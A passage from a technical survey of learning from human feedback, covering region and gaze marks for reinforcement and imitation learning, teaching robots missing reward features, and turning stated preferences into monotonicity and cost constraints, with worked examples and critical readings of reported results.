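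blurred copy = M × original + (1 − M) × blurred original

with M equal to 1 inside the boxes and 0 outside. They chose a blur because it adds nothing new to the picture. A blacked-out patch might look like an object, for instance in their taxi game, where a black square is the destination.

Two losses use these copies. The agent keeps a *Q-value* for each action in each state, which estimates the total reward it can expect after taking that action. The *advantage* of an action is its Q-value minus the highest Q-value in that state. If the person calls an action good, the *advantage loss* is the amount by which its Q-value falls short of the highest. If the person calls the action with the highest Q-value bad, the loss pushes that value down until it is at least 0.05 below the next highest. Suppose a driving agent gives braking a Q-value of 1.0 and accelerating 1.2. Labelling braking "good"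 gives a loss of 0.2, and labelling accelerating "bad" gives a loss of 0.25. The program computes this loss on the original picture and on the blurred copies, so the agent learns from one label that braking was right in all six versions of the scene.

The *invariance loss* compares Q-values directly:

invariance loss = average over copies and actions of |Q(original, action) − Q(copy, action)|

If blurring the billboards changes the value of braking from 1.0 to 1.1 and the value of accelerating from 1.2 to 0.9, the average difference for this copy is 0.2. An agent could bring this loss to zero by giving every picture the same Q-values, so the loss is useful only alongside the score and the labels. Guan and colleagues gave it a tenth of the weight of the advantage loss. Each use of the blurred copies helped on its own, and combining them worked best.

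The blur also limits what the agent learns to ignore. A large patch of uniform colour looks almost the same after blurring, so the agent can still rely on it with little penalty.

### EXPAND in five games

Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on Pixel-Taxi, in which a taxi has to pick up the right passenger from several and drive them to the destination, and on the Atari games Pong, Asterix, Enduro and Montezuma's Revenge (first room only). In these tests, a program simulated the human feedback. It took its labels from agents that had already learned the games and drew the boxes using hand-written rules.

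The main comparisons were with DQN-Feedback, which is the same system without the boxes, and DQN-TAMER, an earlier method that also learns from the score and from good and bad labels. In Pixel-Taxi and Pong, EXPAND came close to the best possible play with 35 per cent less practice. In Enduro, it consistently scored above 60 after 80,000 steps, while DQN-TAMER needed 120,000. It also did considerably better than DQN-TAMER in the other two games, but in Montezuma's Revenge it only matched the system without boxes.

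Guan and colleagues also tried blurring or cropping the whole picture, two common ways to get more out of training images. Neither helped, and in some games they made the agent worse. EXPAND's benefit therefore came from knowing which parts to blur.

EXPAND reportedly needs over 30 per cent fewer "human signals". Each labelled state counts as one signal, whether the label comes alone or with several boxes. Because a program gave feedback at fixed intervals, an agent that needed 35 per cent less practice automatically used 35 per cent less feedback, so the figure is not a separate measurement. A program also drew the boxes, so the figure leaves out the time a person would have spent drawing them.

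A small study with people gives some idea of how long marking takes. Three graduate students trained agents to play Enduro for up to 30 minutes per run. They gave an average of 2,026 labels with boxes using EXPAND, and 2,405 labels when they didn't have to mark anything, so each label took about 19 per cent longer with boxes. If people also needed 30 per cent fewer labels with boxes, they would save about 17 per cent of the time. The agents trained with boxes did clearly better after the same 30 minutes, but Enduro suits the method because the detector could find nearly everything that mattered.

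### From gaze points to a mask

Guan and colleagues also tried the second use of a marked region, training the network's internal activity to match the boxes. The agent failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five games. The researchers suspected that matching the boxes conflicted with earning reward, and that trial-and-error learning was too unstable to add this extra objective.

Matching has worked better in *imitation learning*, where the agent copies recorded demonstrations and the correct action is known for every picture. The simplest version, *behaviour cloning*, trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action from the picture. An eye tracker can collect marks while demonstrators play or drive, without any extra work from them. Saran, Zhang and colleagues earlier added a loss that penalises the network for ignoring places where the demonstrator looked. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade,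 Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) matches the network's activity to the whole gaze pattern, which also discourages activity where the demonstrator did not look.

A single gaze point would make a poor mask. People remember what they looked at a moment ago, and they often look at an object shortly before it becomes important. For each frame i, GABRIL therefore combines the gaze points from up to k frames before and after it:

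mask_i = Σⱼ α^|j| × spot(gaze point in frame i + j, width γ / β^|j|)

The sum runs from j = −k to k, and a *spot* is a round patch that fades towards its edge, with its width set by γ. In the Atari games α was 0.7, so a gaze point two frames away counted about half as much as the current one. With β at 0.99, spots from more distant frames were slightly wider. The program then rescales the mask to run from 0 to 1. If someone looks at the same place for several frames, the spots add up, while quick jumps between places barely show in the mask. The program can use future frames because it has the complete recording before training starts.

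The network turns each picture into a grid of internal activity before it chooses an action. GABRIL averages the strength of this activity at each position, converts the result to shares that add up to 1, stretches it to the size of the picture and compares it with the mask:

total loss = imitation loss + λ × average squared difference between activity map and gaze mask

The agent needs no eye tracker after training, because the gaze only affects the loss.

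Banayeeanzade and colleagues justify the method with a proof that makes two assumptions. The first is that gaze doesn't depend on *confounders*, things that accompany the right action without causing it. In the dashboard example, the driver would look at the same places whether or not the brake light on the dashboard was lit. The second is that the network's internal representation contains exactly the same information as the gaze mask. If both hold, confounders can't mislead the agent, because its representation contains no information about them.

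Neither assumption holds in practice, as they acknowledge. Experts get distracted, and an agent that knew only where the driver was looking would not know whether the traffic light there was red or green. The proof is a reason to try the method, but not a guarantee about the trained agent. The researchers made the first assumption more likely to hold in their data by telling participants to look only at the screen and discarding episodes in which participants were distracted.

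Activity is also an indirect measure of what the agent relies on. A network can have weak activity at the dashboard light and still base its decision on the light if later layers give that activity a large weight. EXPAND's invariance loss avoids this problem by measuring whether the agent's Q-values change, but it only covers image changes that a blur can make.

### What gaze added in games and driving

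The Atari data consist of 1,160 minutes of play in 15 games. Each game also had a confounded version, in which a symbol on the screen showed the previous action. Since players often repeat an action, an agent can predict the next one fairly well by copying the action shown, without learning to play.

The agent trained with gaze outscored behaviour cloning in 12 of the 15 normal games and 14 of the 15 confounded ones. The table gives the average improvement over behaviour cloning for GABRIL and the strongest competing methods. OREO randomly hides whole objects during training and uses no gaze. GMD randomly switches off parts of the network's activity, using gaze to decide where.

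| Method | Normal games | Confounded games |
|---|---|---|
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GMD | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| GABRIL with GMD | 22.7% | 32.7% |

In the normal games, GABRIL alone did no better on average than OREO, which needs no eye tracker. Its advantage appeared when there was a confounder to ignore, as the theory predicts. The added symbol still cut GABRIL's score in Q*bert by 37 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for behaviour cloning. In Demon Attack, gaze gave hardly any protection, as GABRIL lost 61 per cent and behaviour cloning 64 per cent.

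Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that on Atari, GABRIL's improvement over behaviour cloning is around 179 per cent more than that of other methods. They don't show the calculation, but the figure may come from their table. The improvements for GABRIL with GMD add up to 55.4, which is 1.79 times, or 79 per cent more than, the 30.9 total for the best rival results (13.0 for OREO and 17.9 for GMD). If so, the figure describes GABRIL combined with GMD, which also needs gaze information while the agent is playing. The improvement from GABRIL alone is 1.30 times that of the best rivals.

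The driving dataset is much smaller, with 71 minutes of data from a simulator called CARLA. It contains 200 demonstrations of 10 tasks that the researchers picked for their high risk of causal confusion. The driving score combines how much of the route the agent completes with deductions for collisions and other faults. On routes from the training data, Banayeeanzade and colleagues report scores of 49.68 for behaviour cloning and 57.90 for GABRIL, a gain of 8.22 points. This gain, from GABRIL alone, is 76 per cent larger than the next best method's gain of 4.67 points.

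That runner-up, from *Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents via Gaze Supervision*, combines blurring with training on the network's internal activity. It makes two copies of each picture, one with the unimportant parts blurred and one with the important parts blurred, and trains the network to represent the original more like the first copy than the second.

On new routes, the 76 per cent advantage disappears. GABRIL scored 25.55, and an older method called AGIL scored 25.44. AGIL feeds the network a second copy of the picture that shows only what the person looked at, so it needs gaze information during driving as well as training. Three of the other gaze methods, including Saran and colleagues' method, scored below plain behaviour cloning on both old and new routes, so recording gaze does not guarantee a better driver. Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained only one driving agent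 per method, so chance may have affected the ranking.

The method can work when only some frames have gaze data. In two of the Atari games, agents still did reasonably well when trained with only 20 per cent of the gaze data. The best value of λ was 10 for Atari and 0.0001 for driving, so anyone who applies the method to a new task has to search for a suitable value.

### Letting a vision-language model do the marking

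A model with enough general knowledge might supply the marks if they only have to show which objects matter for a task. *AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The model receives sample frames from a demonstration, but no description of the task, and returns a summary of the situation and a list of objects that may appear. A detector finds these objects in every frame, and a tracker follows them. Whenever an object enters or leaves the scene, the vision-language model receives the current frame and the demonstrator's action, and picks the objects that explain the action. For example, it usually keeps a pedestrian who is on the road and removes one who is on the pavement.

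The program builds a mask from spots at the centres of these objects, including their positions in the previous four frames. Unlike GABRIL's loss, its loss penalises only activity outside the mask and sets no target level inside it. This follows the reasoning of Ross and colleagues, who suppressed the irrelevant parts because nobody knows how strong the response to the relevant ones should be.

Gong and colleagues used the driving demonstrations from GABRIL but ignored the recorded gaze. Their agent scored 62.36 on familiar routes and 30.17 on new ones, compared with 47.83 and 12.20 for behaviour cloning. It beat the best method that used human gaze by about 2.2 points on familiar routes and 1.7 on new ones, but both leads are smaller than the standard errors of the agent's scores, which were 3.89 and 2.83. The results support the claim that a model's marks can do about as well as recorded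 gaze on these roads, but not that they do better.

Tracking objects over time mattered as much as the choice of objects. When the mask used only the current frame, the agent scored 49.83 on familiar routes, 2 points above behaviour cloning. Such a mask leaves out any object the detector misses in that frame, and the agent then learns to ignore it.

On a real robot arm, the method succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts to lift a carrot or pull a pot, compared with 8 of 40 for behaviour cloning. Half of the attempts had distracting objects in the background, and behaviour cloning succeeded in only one of those. These tests did not include a comparison with gaze because no gaze data had been recorded.

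The vision-language model rates the importance of objects only when the set of visible objects changes. If a pedestrian steps from the pavement onto the road while the same objects stay in view, the old rating still applies, and the agent may learn to ignore the pedestrian. Like FLEX, the method relies on a model's common sense about what matters. Driving in traffic depends mostly on shared rules, so the CARLA results provide little evidence about tasks in which people want different things.

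### Recorded gaze in robot policies

In 2026, researchers applied gaze to much larger networks. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera pictures and an instruction such as "open the rice cooker", and outputs movements for a robot. These models divide each picture into patches and assign every patch a share of their *attention*, with the shares adding up to 1. A gaze mask can be expressed as shares in the same way, which makes the two easy to compare:

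gaze loss = λ × Σ G × log(G / S)

G is a patch's share of the person's gaze, S is its share of the model's attention, and the sum runs over all patches. The loss is high when the model gives little attention to a patch that the person looked at. Patches that the person ignored add nothing to the loss directly, but attention on them leaves less for the patches the person looked at.

Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, had no recorded gaze for their robot data, so they used a model that predicts where people would look. With the gaze weight λ set to 0.001, average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, rose from 82.0 to 90.8 per cent. At 0.01 the benefit was almost gone, and at 10 success fell to 41.6 per cent. Forcing the model to copy human gaze closely does harm because people look at things for many reasons, and a robot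 arm may need visual information that a person gets from peripheral vision or touch.

*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, October 2026) used recorded gaze instead of predicted gaze. Twenty people gave 12,000 demonstrations by steering a two-armed robot through 40 tasks, such as placing a pill in a case, while watching the robot's camera picture on a screen with an eye tracker. Each person saw the picture from only one of the robot's three cameras at a time, so the program had to work out where each gaze point would lie in the other two pictures.

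Gaze raised the success rate from 48.1 to 58.6 per cent over 18 tasks on the real robot, with 100 attempts per task and method. The rate rose on every task, by between 3 and 25 percentage points. When the researchers moved objects or added distractors, gaze still raised the success rate from 40.3 to 50.3 per cent.

Pani and colleagues also checked whether the content of the gaze mattered, or whether any pressure on the model's attention would have helped. For six of the tasks, they trained the model with different targets for its attention:

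| Target for the model's attention | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| All patches equally | 49.5% |
| Centre of the picture | 55.5% |
| Predicted gaze | 67.2% |
| Recorded gaze | 73.5% |

The two uninformative targets made the robot perform worse than having no target, so the improvement came from where people looked. Gaze from the wrong moment or the wrong demonstration would be a stricter control, since it would look like human gaze without matching the scene. Predicted gaze provided a little over half of the benefit, whereas AutoFocus-IL nearly tied with human gaze. These results are compatible because the gaze predictor only estimated where a person would look, while AutoFocus-IL chose objects based on the task and the action.

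Success again depended heavily on λ, the weight of the gaze loss. On the same six tasks, it was 73.5 per cent with a λ of 0.001, 58.0 per cent with 0.01 and 38.0 per cent with 10. Picking the best setting on the tasks being reported can inflate results, but the 12 tasks outside this comparison still gained almost 9 points on average.

Better transfer of gaze points between cameras might improve the results further. The program could not find a reliable match for 29 per cent of the gaze points in the right wrist camera and 21 per cent in the left, so it used the centre of the picture for those points. As the table shows, a centre target on its own made the results worse overall.

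Gaze can also serve as an instruction while the robot is working. In *Gaze2Act* (2026), the operator of a humanoid robot wears eye-tracking glasses. The spoken or written command can be as vague as "handover the outlined object", because the operator's gaze picks out the object and the point where the robot should grasp it. If the operator looks from one cup to another, the target changes at once. A robot trained with GazeAct can't take such directions, but it works without anyone watching.

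## What if the system has no feature for what the person cares about?

A person can mark only objects that appear in the picture, such as a laptop, and pick only features that are on the list, such as "clearance". Designers write such lists in advance and can't foresee everything users will care about. If a feature is missing, the robot still has to interpret what people do using only the features it has.

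Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied the problem with a robot arm that carries a cup and learns from pushes. When someone pushes the arm, the robot works out the path that would result and compares it with the path it had planned. A standard method then changes the weight of each feature:

new weight = old weight − α × (feature total on pushed path − feature total on planned path)

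A higher weight makes the robot try harder to keep that feature low, and α sets the size of the change in weight. Suppose the robot has features for its height above the table and the tilt of the cup, but none for its distance from people. Someone pushes the arm sideways because it passes too close to them, and the push also lowers it slightly. The height total falls, so the weight on height rises. The robot then carries the cup closer to the table, which the person didn't ask for.

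Basu and colleagues' method keeps a probability for every candidate set of weights, but this doesn't solve the problem of a missing feature. The method can only shift probability between weights for the known features, and none of those weights describe what the person wants.

### Detecting that a feature is missing

The robot can detect the problem from wasted effort. A person who wanted the arm lower would have pushed it down, and a sideways push is an inefficient way to lower it. The robot therefore calculates the smallest push, u*, that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push, u:

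β = k / (2 × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here ‖u‖² is the squared size of the push, and k is the number of directions in which a push can act. The result is an estimate of the rationality coefficient. A low value means the push looks almost random given the robot's features.

In a simplified example with three directions, suppose the person pushes sideways with a force of 10 and down with a force of 2. The squared size of this push is 104. A push of 2 straight down, with a squared size of 4, would have lowered the arm just as much, so β is 3 / (2 × (104 − 4)) = 0.015. If the person pushes down with a force of 2 but sideways with only 0.5, the squared size is 4.25 and β is 3 / (2 × (4.25 − 4)) = 6.

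To test this, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a real robot arm to correct its height, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. They calculated what β would have been if the robot's model had included only some of these features. β was significantly higher when the model included the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). The estimates were close to zero for missing features. They varied widely for included features because some people pushed more efficiently than others, so a clumsy push to correct an included feature can look like a push to correct a missing one.

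In this early method, the robot learns less from a push that seems less relevant to the features it knows. This reduces the harm from misreading the push, but the robot still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extended the test to demonstrations. The robot holds a joint belief over the weights and β, and if no weights explain a demonstration well, the belief shifts towards low values of β. They also point out that the robot may explain a demonstration fairly well with the wrong features and treat the rest as noise. This is more likely with a richer model, which can fit more things by accident, and only more varied input from the person will reveal the mistake.

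Merker and colleagues' method looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations. It can't find a missing feature, because the robot can measure how much a feature varies only if it can already calculate that feature.

### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a robot that can't explain a person's push stops and asks them to teach it the missing feature. The person gives *feature traces* by guiding the robot's arm from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, without letting the feature increase on the way. To teach nearness to a laptop, they hold the robot's hand directly above the laptop and move it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeat this in other directions and from other heights. To teach the tilt of a cup, they start with the cup upside down and turn it upright.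 Asking for a number for every position instead would take a great many answers, and people are unreliable at giving such numbers.

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) describe the training in detail in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*. The feature should be stronger in every earlier state of a trace than in every later one, so each pair of states provides a comparison. A small neural network, φ, takes the robot's raw measurements and outputs one number for the feature. The Bradley-Terry formula, with φ in place of the total reward, turns the numbers for two states, s and s′, into P(s ≻ s′). This is the probability that the feature is stronger in s than in s′, not that the person prefers s.

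Take a trace with four states: s₀ is directly above the laptop, and s₁, s₂ and s₃ are 10, 20 and 30 centimetres away. Suppose that the network currently gives them the values 3, 2, 1 and 0. The trace yields six pairs, and each adds the negative logarithm of its probability to the loss:

| Pair from the trace | Difference in φ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ ≻ s₁ | 1 | 0.31 |
| s₀ ≻ s₂ | 2 | 0.13 |
| s₀ ≻ s₃ | 3 | 0.05 |
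| s₁ ≻ s₂ | 1 | 0.31 |
| s₁ ≻ s₃ | 2 | 0.13 |
| s₂ ≻ s₃ | 1 | 0.31 |

The total is 1.24. If the network had the values of s₁ and s₂ the wrong way round, it would be 2.24.

These pairs put the states of each trace in order, but they don't make different traces agree with each other. A second term therefore encourages all traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low one:

total loss = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′) − λ × Σ [log P(t ≻ t′) + log P(t′ ≻ t)]

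The first sum runs over the ordered pairs, and the second over pairs of starting states and pairs of end states. A pair adds least to the second sum when the network gives both states the same value. Traces in the experiments had 31 states on average. Ten traces of that length give 4,650 ordered pairs but only 90 pairs that should be equal, so Bobu and colleagues set λ to 10 and repeated the equal pairs in the data. If a person can't start where the feature is strongest, they can give a percentage for how strong it is at the start or end.

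The pairs don't determine how steeply the feature falls. A person may think most of the danger to the laptop disappears in the first 10 centimetres, while the network learns a steady decline over 30.

Finally, the robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero. It then applies the weight rule again to the push it couldn't explain, but updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most, which should be the new one. In the example, the sideways push now raises the weight on nearness to the person and doesn't change the weight on height. The 2022 paper calls the weighted sum a reward but keeps the minus sign in the rule, which would make the robot do the opposite of what the person wants. The rule works if the sum is a cost, as in the 2018 paper.

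### Experts and novices teach a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues first taught a real seven-jointed robot arm six features. These included the height above the table, the tilt of the cup, nearness to a laptop and nearness to a person, who needed more room in front than at the side. People familiar with the algorithm recorded 20 traces for most features and 40 for the two most complex ones. The researchers then measured the mean squared error between the network's output and the true feature at 10,000 positions, and divided it by the error of an untrained network. The resulting ratio was well below 1 and fell with more traces. Four traces were enough for table height and nearness to the laptop, but other features needed more.

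The next test gave the robot two features and left out a third. The baseline was a neural network that received the two known features and learned from demonstrations alone. Each method had up to 10 traces or demonstrations, and the demonstrations were about twice as long as the traces. The reward learned with traces was closer to the true one at every amount of data (p < 0.0001). Its error fell steadily with more data, while the baseline's did not. The set-up somewhat favoured traces, because the true reward was a weighted sum of features and only the method with traces assumed this from the start.

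Twelve people new to the method then taught three features in an online simulator, giving 10 traces for each. Their features had much lower errors than an untrained network (p < 0.0001) and did not differ significantly from features that experts taught in the same simulator (p = 0.096), though with so few people, a real difference could still exist. Several participants said they knew which traces to give but found it hard to move the arm with a mouse. All had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach and showed them a picture of each. The study therefore doesn't show whether people can work out which feature a robot is missing.

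When the robot lacked only one feature, the novices' traces still led to a better reward than the baseline (p < 0.0001), even though the baseline used expert demonstrations on the real arm. The advantage disappeared when the robot had to learn every feature from novices. Learning every feature from expert traces had worked well, especially for rewards with two or three features. Errors in several features probably add up, so the method looks more useful for adding a missing feature to a good list than for building a list from scratch.

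Traces can also cause causal confusion, where the network learns to rely on measurements that only happen to change along with the feature. Moving the arm away from a laptop, for example, changes the positions of many joints and the rotation of the robot's hand. When the network received all 36 raw measurements, accidental correlations made it learn two of the six features much less well. The researchers therefore gave it either the 27 positions or the 9 numbers for rotation, depending on the feature. An automatic method chose correctly between the two about 85 per cent of the time, so a person who teaches a new feature may also have to say which raw measurements it depends on.

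### Asking which behaviours are alike

To give a trace, a person has to separate one feature from the rest and act it out. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this with *similarity queries*, in which the robot shows three paths and the person picks the two most alike. Two paths that pass the laptop on opposite sides may look very different, but a person who cares about clearance will see them as similar. That person will see a third path as different if it cuts across the keyboard, even if it otherwise follows the first closely.

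A network turns each path into a short list of numbers, and training moves similar paths together and different ones apart:

loss = max(d(P, Q) − d(P, N) + margin, 0) + max(d(P, Q) − d(Q, N) + margin, 0)

P and Q are the two paths the person picked, N is the odd one out, and d is the squared distance between two paths' lists of numbers. The loss is zero once N is at least the margin further from both P and Q than they are from each other.

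In simulation, a program answered the queries based on four features. A representation trained on 1,000 answers predicted those features better than all the alternatives and made new preferences easier to learn. One trained on 100 answers was of little use for the simulated arm, where each path was a list of 2,037 numbers. Networks trained on the same number of ordinary preference comparisons often did worse than an untrained network. Bobu and colleagues suggest that such networks learn features that merely correlate with the preferences they were trained on.

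They then collected 100 answers from each of 10 people and pooled them. The resulting representation predicted the two true features twice as well as an untrained network's did. It also helped the robot predict the preferences of a person whose similarity answers it had not used (p = 0.043). The benefit was much smaller than in simulation, and an untrained network is a weak baseline. The researchers had told participants about the two features beforehand, so this study didn't test whether similarity queries can reveal a feature nobody has thought of.

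People have to answer many similarity queries, but they don't have to name or demonstrate anything. The robot gets features without names, and it still needs comparisons to learn which values are good. Some participants found it hard to trade off the two features. If one pair of paths matches in height and another in distance from the laptop, which pair a person picks as more similar depends on which feature matters more to them, so their answers reflect their preferences as well as the features they care about.

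### Asking for softer movements or larger steps

Sometimes a person can easily say how a behaviour should change. For example, someone may want a household robot to walk more softly at night, even though they could not write a formula for softness. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) lets users make such requests directly.

Before the user gets involved, the developers order clips of behaviour by an attribute such as softness or step size, rather than by overall quality. A network learns to score the attribute from these comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula. A second network then learns a reward for any combination of target scores, using labels from the first network. The user watches the robot and asks for more or less of an attribute, and the program repeatedly narrows the range of target scores to find the right one. Another version learns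 small changes to the current behaviour instead, so it doesn't need a fixed number of attributes, but it succeeded less often.

The table compares the target-score version to a method that learns from preference comparisons. Each task had 20 target behaviours. The ranges cover two ways of representing the attributes, and the averages include only successful attempts.

| Task | Success with attributes | Requests needed | Success with comparisons | Comparisons needed |
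|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes | 95–100% | 3.1–4.0 | 100% | 162 |
| Lifting with an arm | 100% | 2.5–2.8 | 60% | 160 |
| Moving like a snake | 80–85% | 4.2–6.4 | 5% | not given |
| Walking | 95–100% | 3.8 | 100% | 85 |

These savings don't include the developers' work. The first network needed about 200 labelled clips to learn two attributes. If labelling a clip takes as much effort as a comparison, attributes save work overall only once the walking robot has at least three users. The targets also suited the method, since each was a particular setting of the attributes it had learned. A formula determined whether the result was close enough to that setting to count as a success, and no person judged it.

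Both versions failed more often near the extremes, such as very soft movement. In the cases Guan and colleagues examined, the first network still scored softness correctly, but the second could not produce a reward that led to the requested behaviour. If a user wants something the developers never labelled, the system still has no feature for it, and the user may have to label clips themselves.

### Features written by a language model

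A language model can write a new feature without labelled clips or traces. In FLEX, the system described in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, a person types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The model assesses whether the existing features cover the complaint. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes code to calculate it. The person doesn't check the code. They watch the robot's new path and type another correction if it is still wrong, so they could miss faulty code that makes a difference only in other situations.

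Besides adding missing features, a system may need to widen features that are too narrow and ignore irrelevant ones. ALGAE, an earlier system that can only add features, scored 1.00 in simple navigation tasks where the only problem was a missing feature. When the robot also had to widen one feature and ignore another, ALGAE scored 0.69 and FLEX scored 0.99. Breaking the job into steps also helped. A language model that had to rewrite the whole feature list at once scored only 0.64 on the tasks where the only problem was a missing feature.

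In a longer test, a simulated arm received five corrections in a row while the objects around it changed. FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other methods got worse as they collected unnecessary features. The 12 participants in the user study also rated FLEX higher than ALGAE for understanding their intent (p = 0.006) and for performing the task (p = 0.035). Typing a sentence is much less work than giving ten traces, but FLEX also needs demonstrations to learn the weights. Experts supplied those demonstrations when the researchers tested the participants' corrections on data from a real arm.

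Language models can also remove features that someone needs. In simulation, Merker and colleagues had GPT-5.2 filter the features by what a typical person would consider necessary. If the model removes a feature that matters to an unusual user, the robot will never ask about it, and the user is no better off than if the system had never had the feature.

### Features that are hard to teach

The best way to teach a feature depends partly on what kind of feature it is. A trace gives a value to each state, and the states in the arm experiments contained only positions and rotations, not speed, so traces could not have taught the robot to slow down near people. Attributes describe a whole clip, so they can capture softness or speed, but somebody has to label the clips first.

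People may also be unable to give traces for a feature as abstract as comfort, because they don't know where it is strongest or how to reduce it steadily. Similarity queries might help, since people can judge that two movements are alike without knowing why. Language, by contrast, requires the person to notice the problem and put it into words. FLEX's developers tested it on slow movements of rigid objects, and they expect that fast movements or soft materials may involve features that are hard to describe.

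Strict limits are also awkward to teach with traces. If the cup must never cross a certain line, the feature is constant on each side of the line and changes only at the line. A trace still yields ordered pairs of states from the same side, so the network learns a gradual change that doesn't exist.

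## How does a marked feature become a constraint on behaviour?

A person can state a strict limit more easily than they can demonstrate it with traces. A program can turn an instruction such as "Keep the cup away from the laptop" into two kinds of constraint. One restricts the reward model, for example by requiring that more clearance never lower the predicted reward. The other restricts the agent, for example by forbidding it to carry the cup over the laptop. Under the first constraint alone, the agent can still carry the cup over the laptop if the reward for saving time outweighs the reward lost by reducing clearance.

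An importance mark on its own supports neither kind, because it gives no direction and no limit.

### More clearance should never lower the reward

When Metz and colleagues presented *RLHF-Blender* in 2023, they suggested using descriptive feedback as a constraint while training the reward model, so that the presence of a desired feature leads to a higher predicted reward. They gave no formula. The usual way to write such a rule is as a *monotonicity condition*:

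r(x) ≥ r(x′) whenever x has at least as much of feature f as x′ and the two agree on everything else

Gupta, Shukla and colleagues (2019), in *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?*, enforce the condition with a penalty. For a single feature, it works like this:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ max(0, −slope)

The slope is the change in the prediction per unit of the feature, and the sum is over the training examples. Suppose an extra centimetre of clearance raises the predicted reward by 0.5 in one state and lowers it by 0.3 in another. The first state adds nothing to the penalty and the second adds 0.3. This penalty applies only to negative slopes, unlike Ross and colleagues' penalty on irrelevant pixels.

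When there are several features, Gupta and colleagues add up the slopes before checking the sign. A slope of 0.5 for clearance and one of −0.3 for smoothness add up to 0.2, so the check misses the negative slope. *DIM* (2025) avoids this by using a separate penalty for each feature.

Gupta and colleagues tested their penalty on predictions of people's incomes and of airline sales, not on reward models. They compared a network trained with the penalty to a deep lattice network, whose structure guarantees monotonicity. On the income data, the penalised network still broke the rule for about one person in seven and was slightly less accurate (0.908 against 0.917, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On the airline data, it broke the rule in 1.5 per cent of cases, was slightly more accurate (0.722 against 0.708) and trained in less than a fifth of the time.

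A simpler way to get a guarantee comes from *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021). It limits how steeply a network g can rise or fall, and then adds a straight line that rises at least as steeply:

r(x) = g(x) + λ × x_f

If the slope of g never drops below −λ, the slope of r never drops below zero, even in situations missing from the training data.

A guarantee is only as accurate as the statement it is based on. Someone who says that more clearance is better probably means up to half a metre or so, and may dislike a robot that swings the cup around the whole room. Enough comparisons can teach the model this exception if the statement is enforced by a penalty, but not if it is enforced by a guarantee.

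Both versions also compare situations that differ in only one feature, so the condition doesn't determine how much extra path length is worth accepting for more clearance. A reward model that ignores clearance also satisfies the condition, because its reward doesn't fall when only clearance increases.

### A limit or a price

The second kind of constraint applies to the agent. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, use the standard formulation, a *constrained Markov decision process*. Besides the reward, every state and action has a cost, and the agent has to solve this problem:

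maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

The threshold d is the amount of cost that the person will accept. In the penalty form, the cost goes into the reward at a price λ, and no threshold remains:

maximise expected (total reward − λ × total cost)

Suppose the route over the laptop takes 10 steps, 3 of them above it, and the route around it takes 14. The robot loses 1 point of reward for each step, and the penalty form subtracts another λ for each step above the laptop. The first route then scores −10 − 3λ and the second −14. The robot goes around only if 3λ is more than 4, so λ must be more than 4/3.

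A penalty of 2 is therefore enough to make the robot go around the laptop, since going around scores −14 and going over it scores −16. But if someone moves a chair and the detour grows to 17 steps, the robot goes over the laptop again, because −16 is higher than −17. To prevent this, whoever set the penalty would have had to foresee that the chair might be moved. With a hard constraint (d = 0), the robot goes around in both cases.

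If the chair blocks the detour completely, the constrained problem has no solution, and the robot has to stop or ask for help. A robot that is only penalised for moving the cup over the laptop will do so however large the penalty is, unless it has the option of giving up at a smaller penalty.

A threshold above zero limits only the average cost, so individual trips can exceed it. With d = 1.5, the robot could toss a coin before each trip to decide whether to take the short route. Its expected cost would be exactly 1.5, but it would still spend 3 steps above the laptop on about half of its trips.

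### What a goal leaves unsaid

These constraints only help if somebody thinks of them. A goal such as "the cup stands on the coaster" doesn't cover the vase along the way. Even a classifier that recognises the finished state perfectly would accept a room with a broken vase if nobody had trained it to reject broken vases.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a user, Alice, who asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the direct path. The paper relates this to the *frame problem*, an old difficulty in AI in which a description of what should change must also cover everything that should stay the same. People easily forget to mention what should stay the same because the world around them is already that way.

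Penalising every change is crude, because the person may want some of them. A robot can find out which changes are acceptable by asking the person or by looking for evidence in the room.

### Asking what may change

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) sort features into *free* ones, which the robot may change, *locked* ones, which it must not change, and *unknown* ones. The robot treats unknown features as locked until the person gives permission to change them. In their example, the robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route dirties a carpet. The others go through an open doorway and then a second door, which the robot has to open. On two of these the robot also moves a box, and on the slowest it walks around the boxes.

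The robot finds its best permitted plan with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem:

maximise Σ x(s, a) × r(s, a), with x(s, a) = 0 wherever a locked or unknown feature has changed

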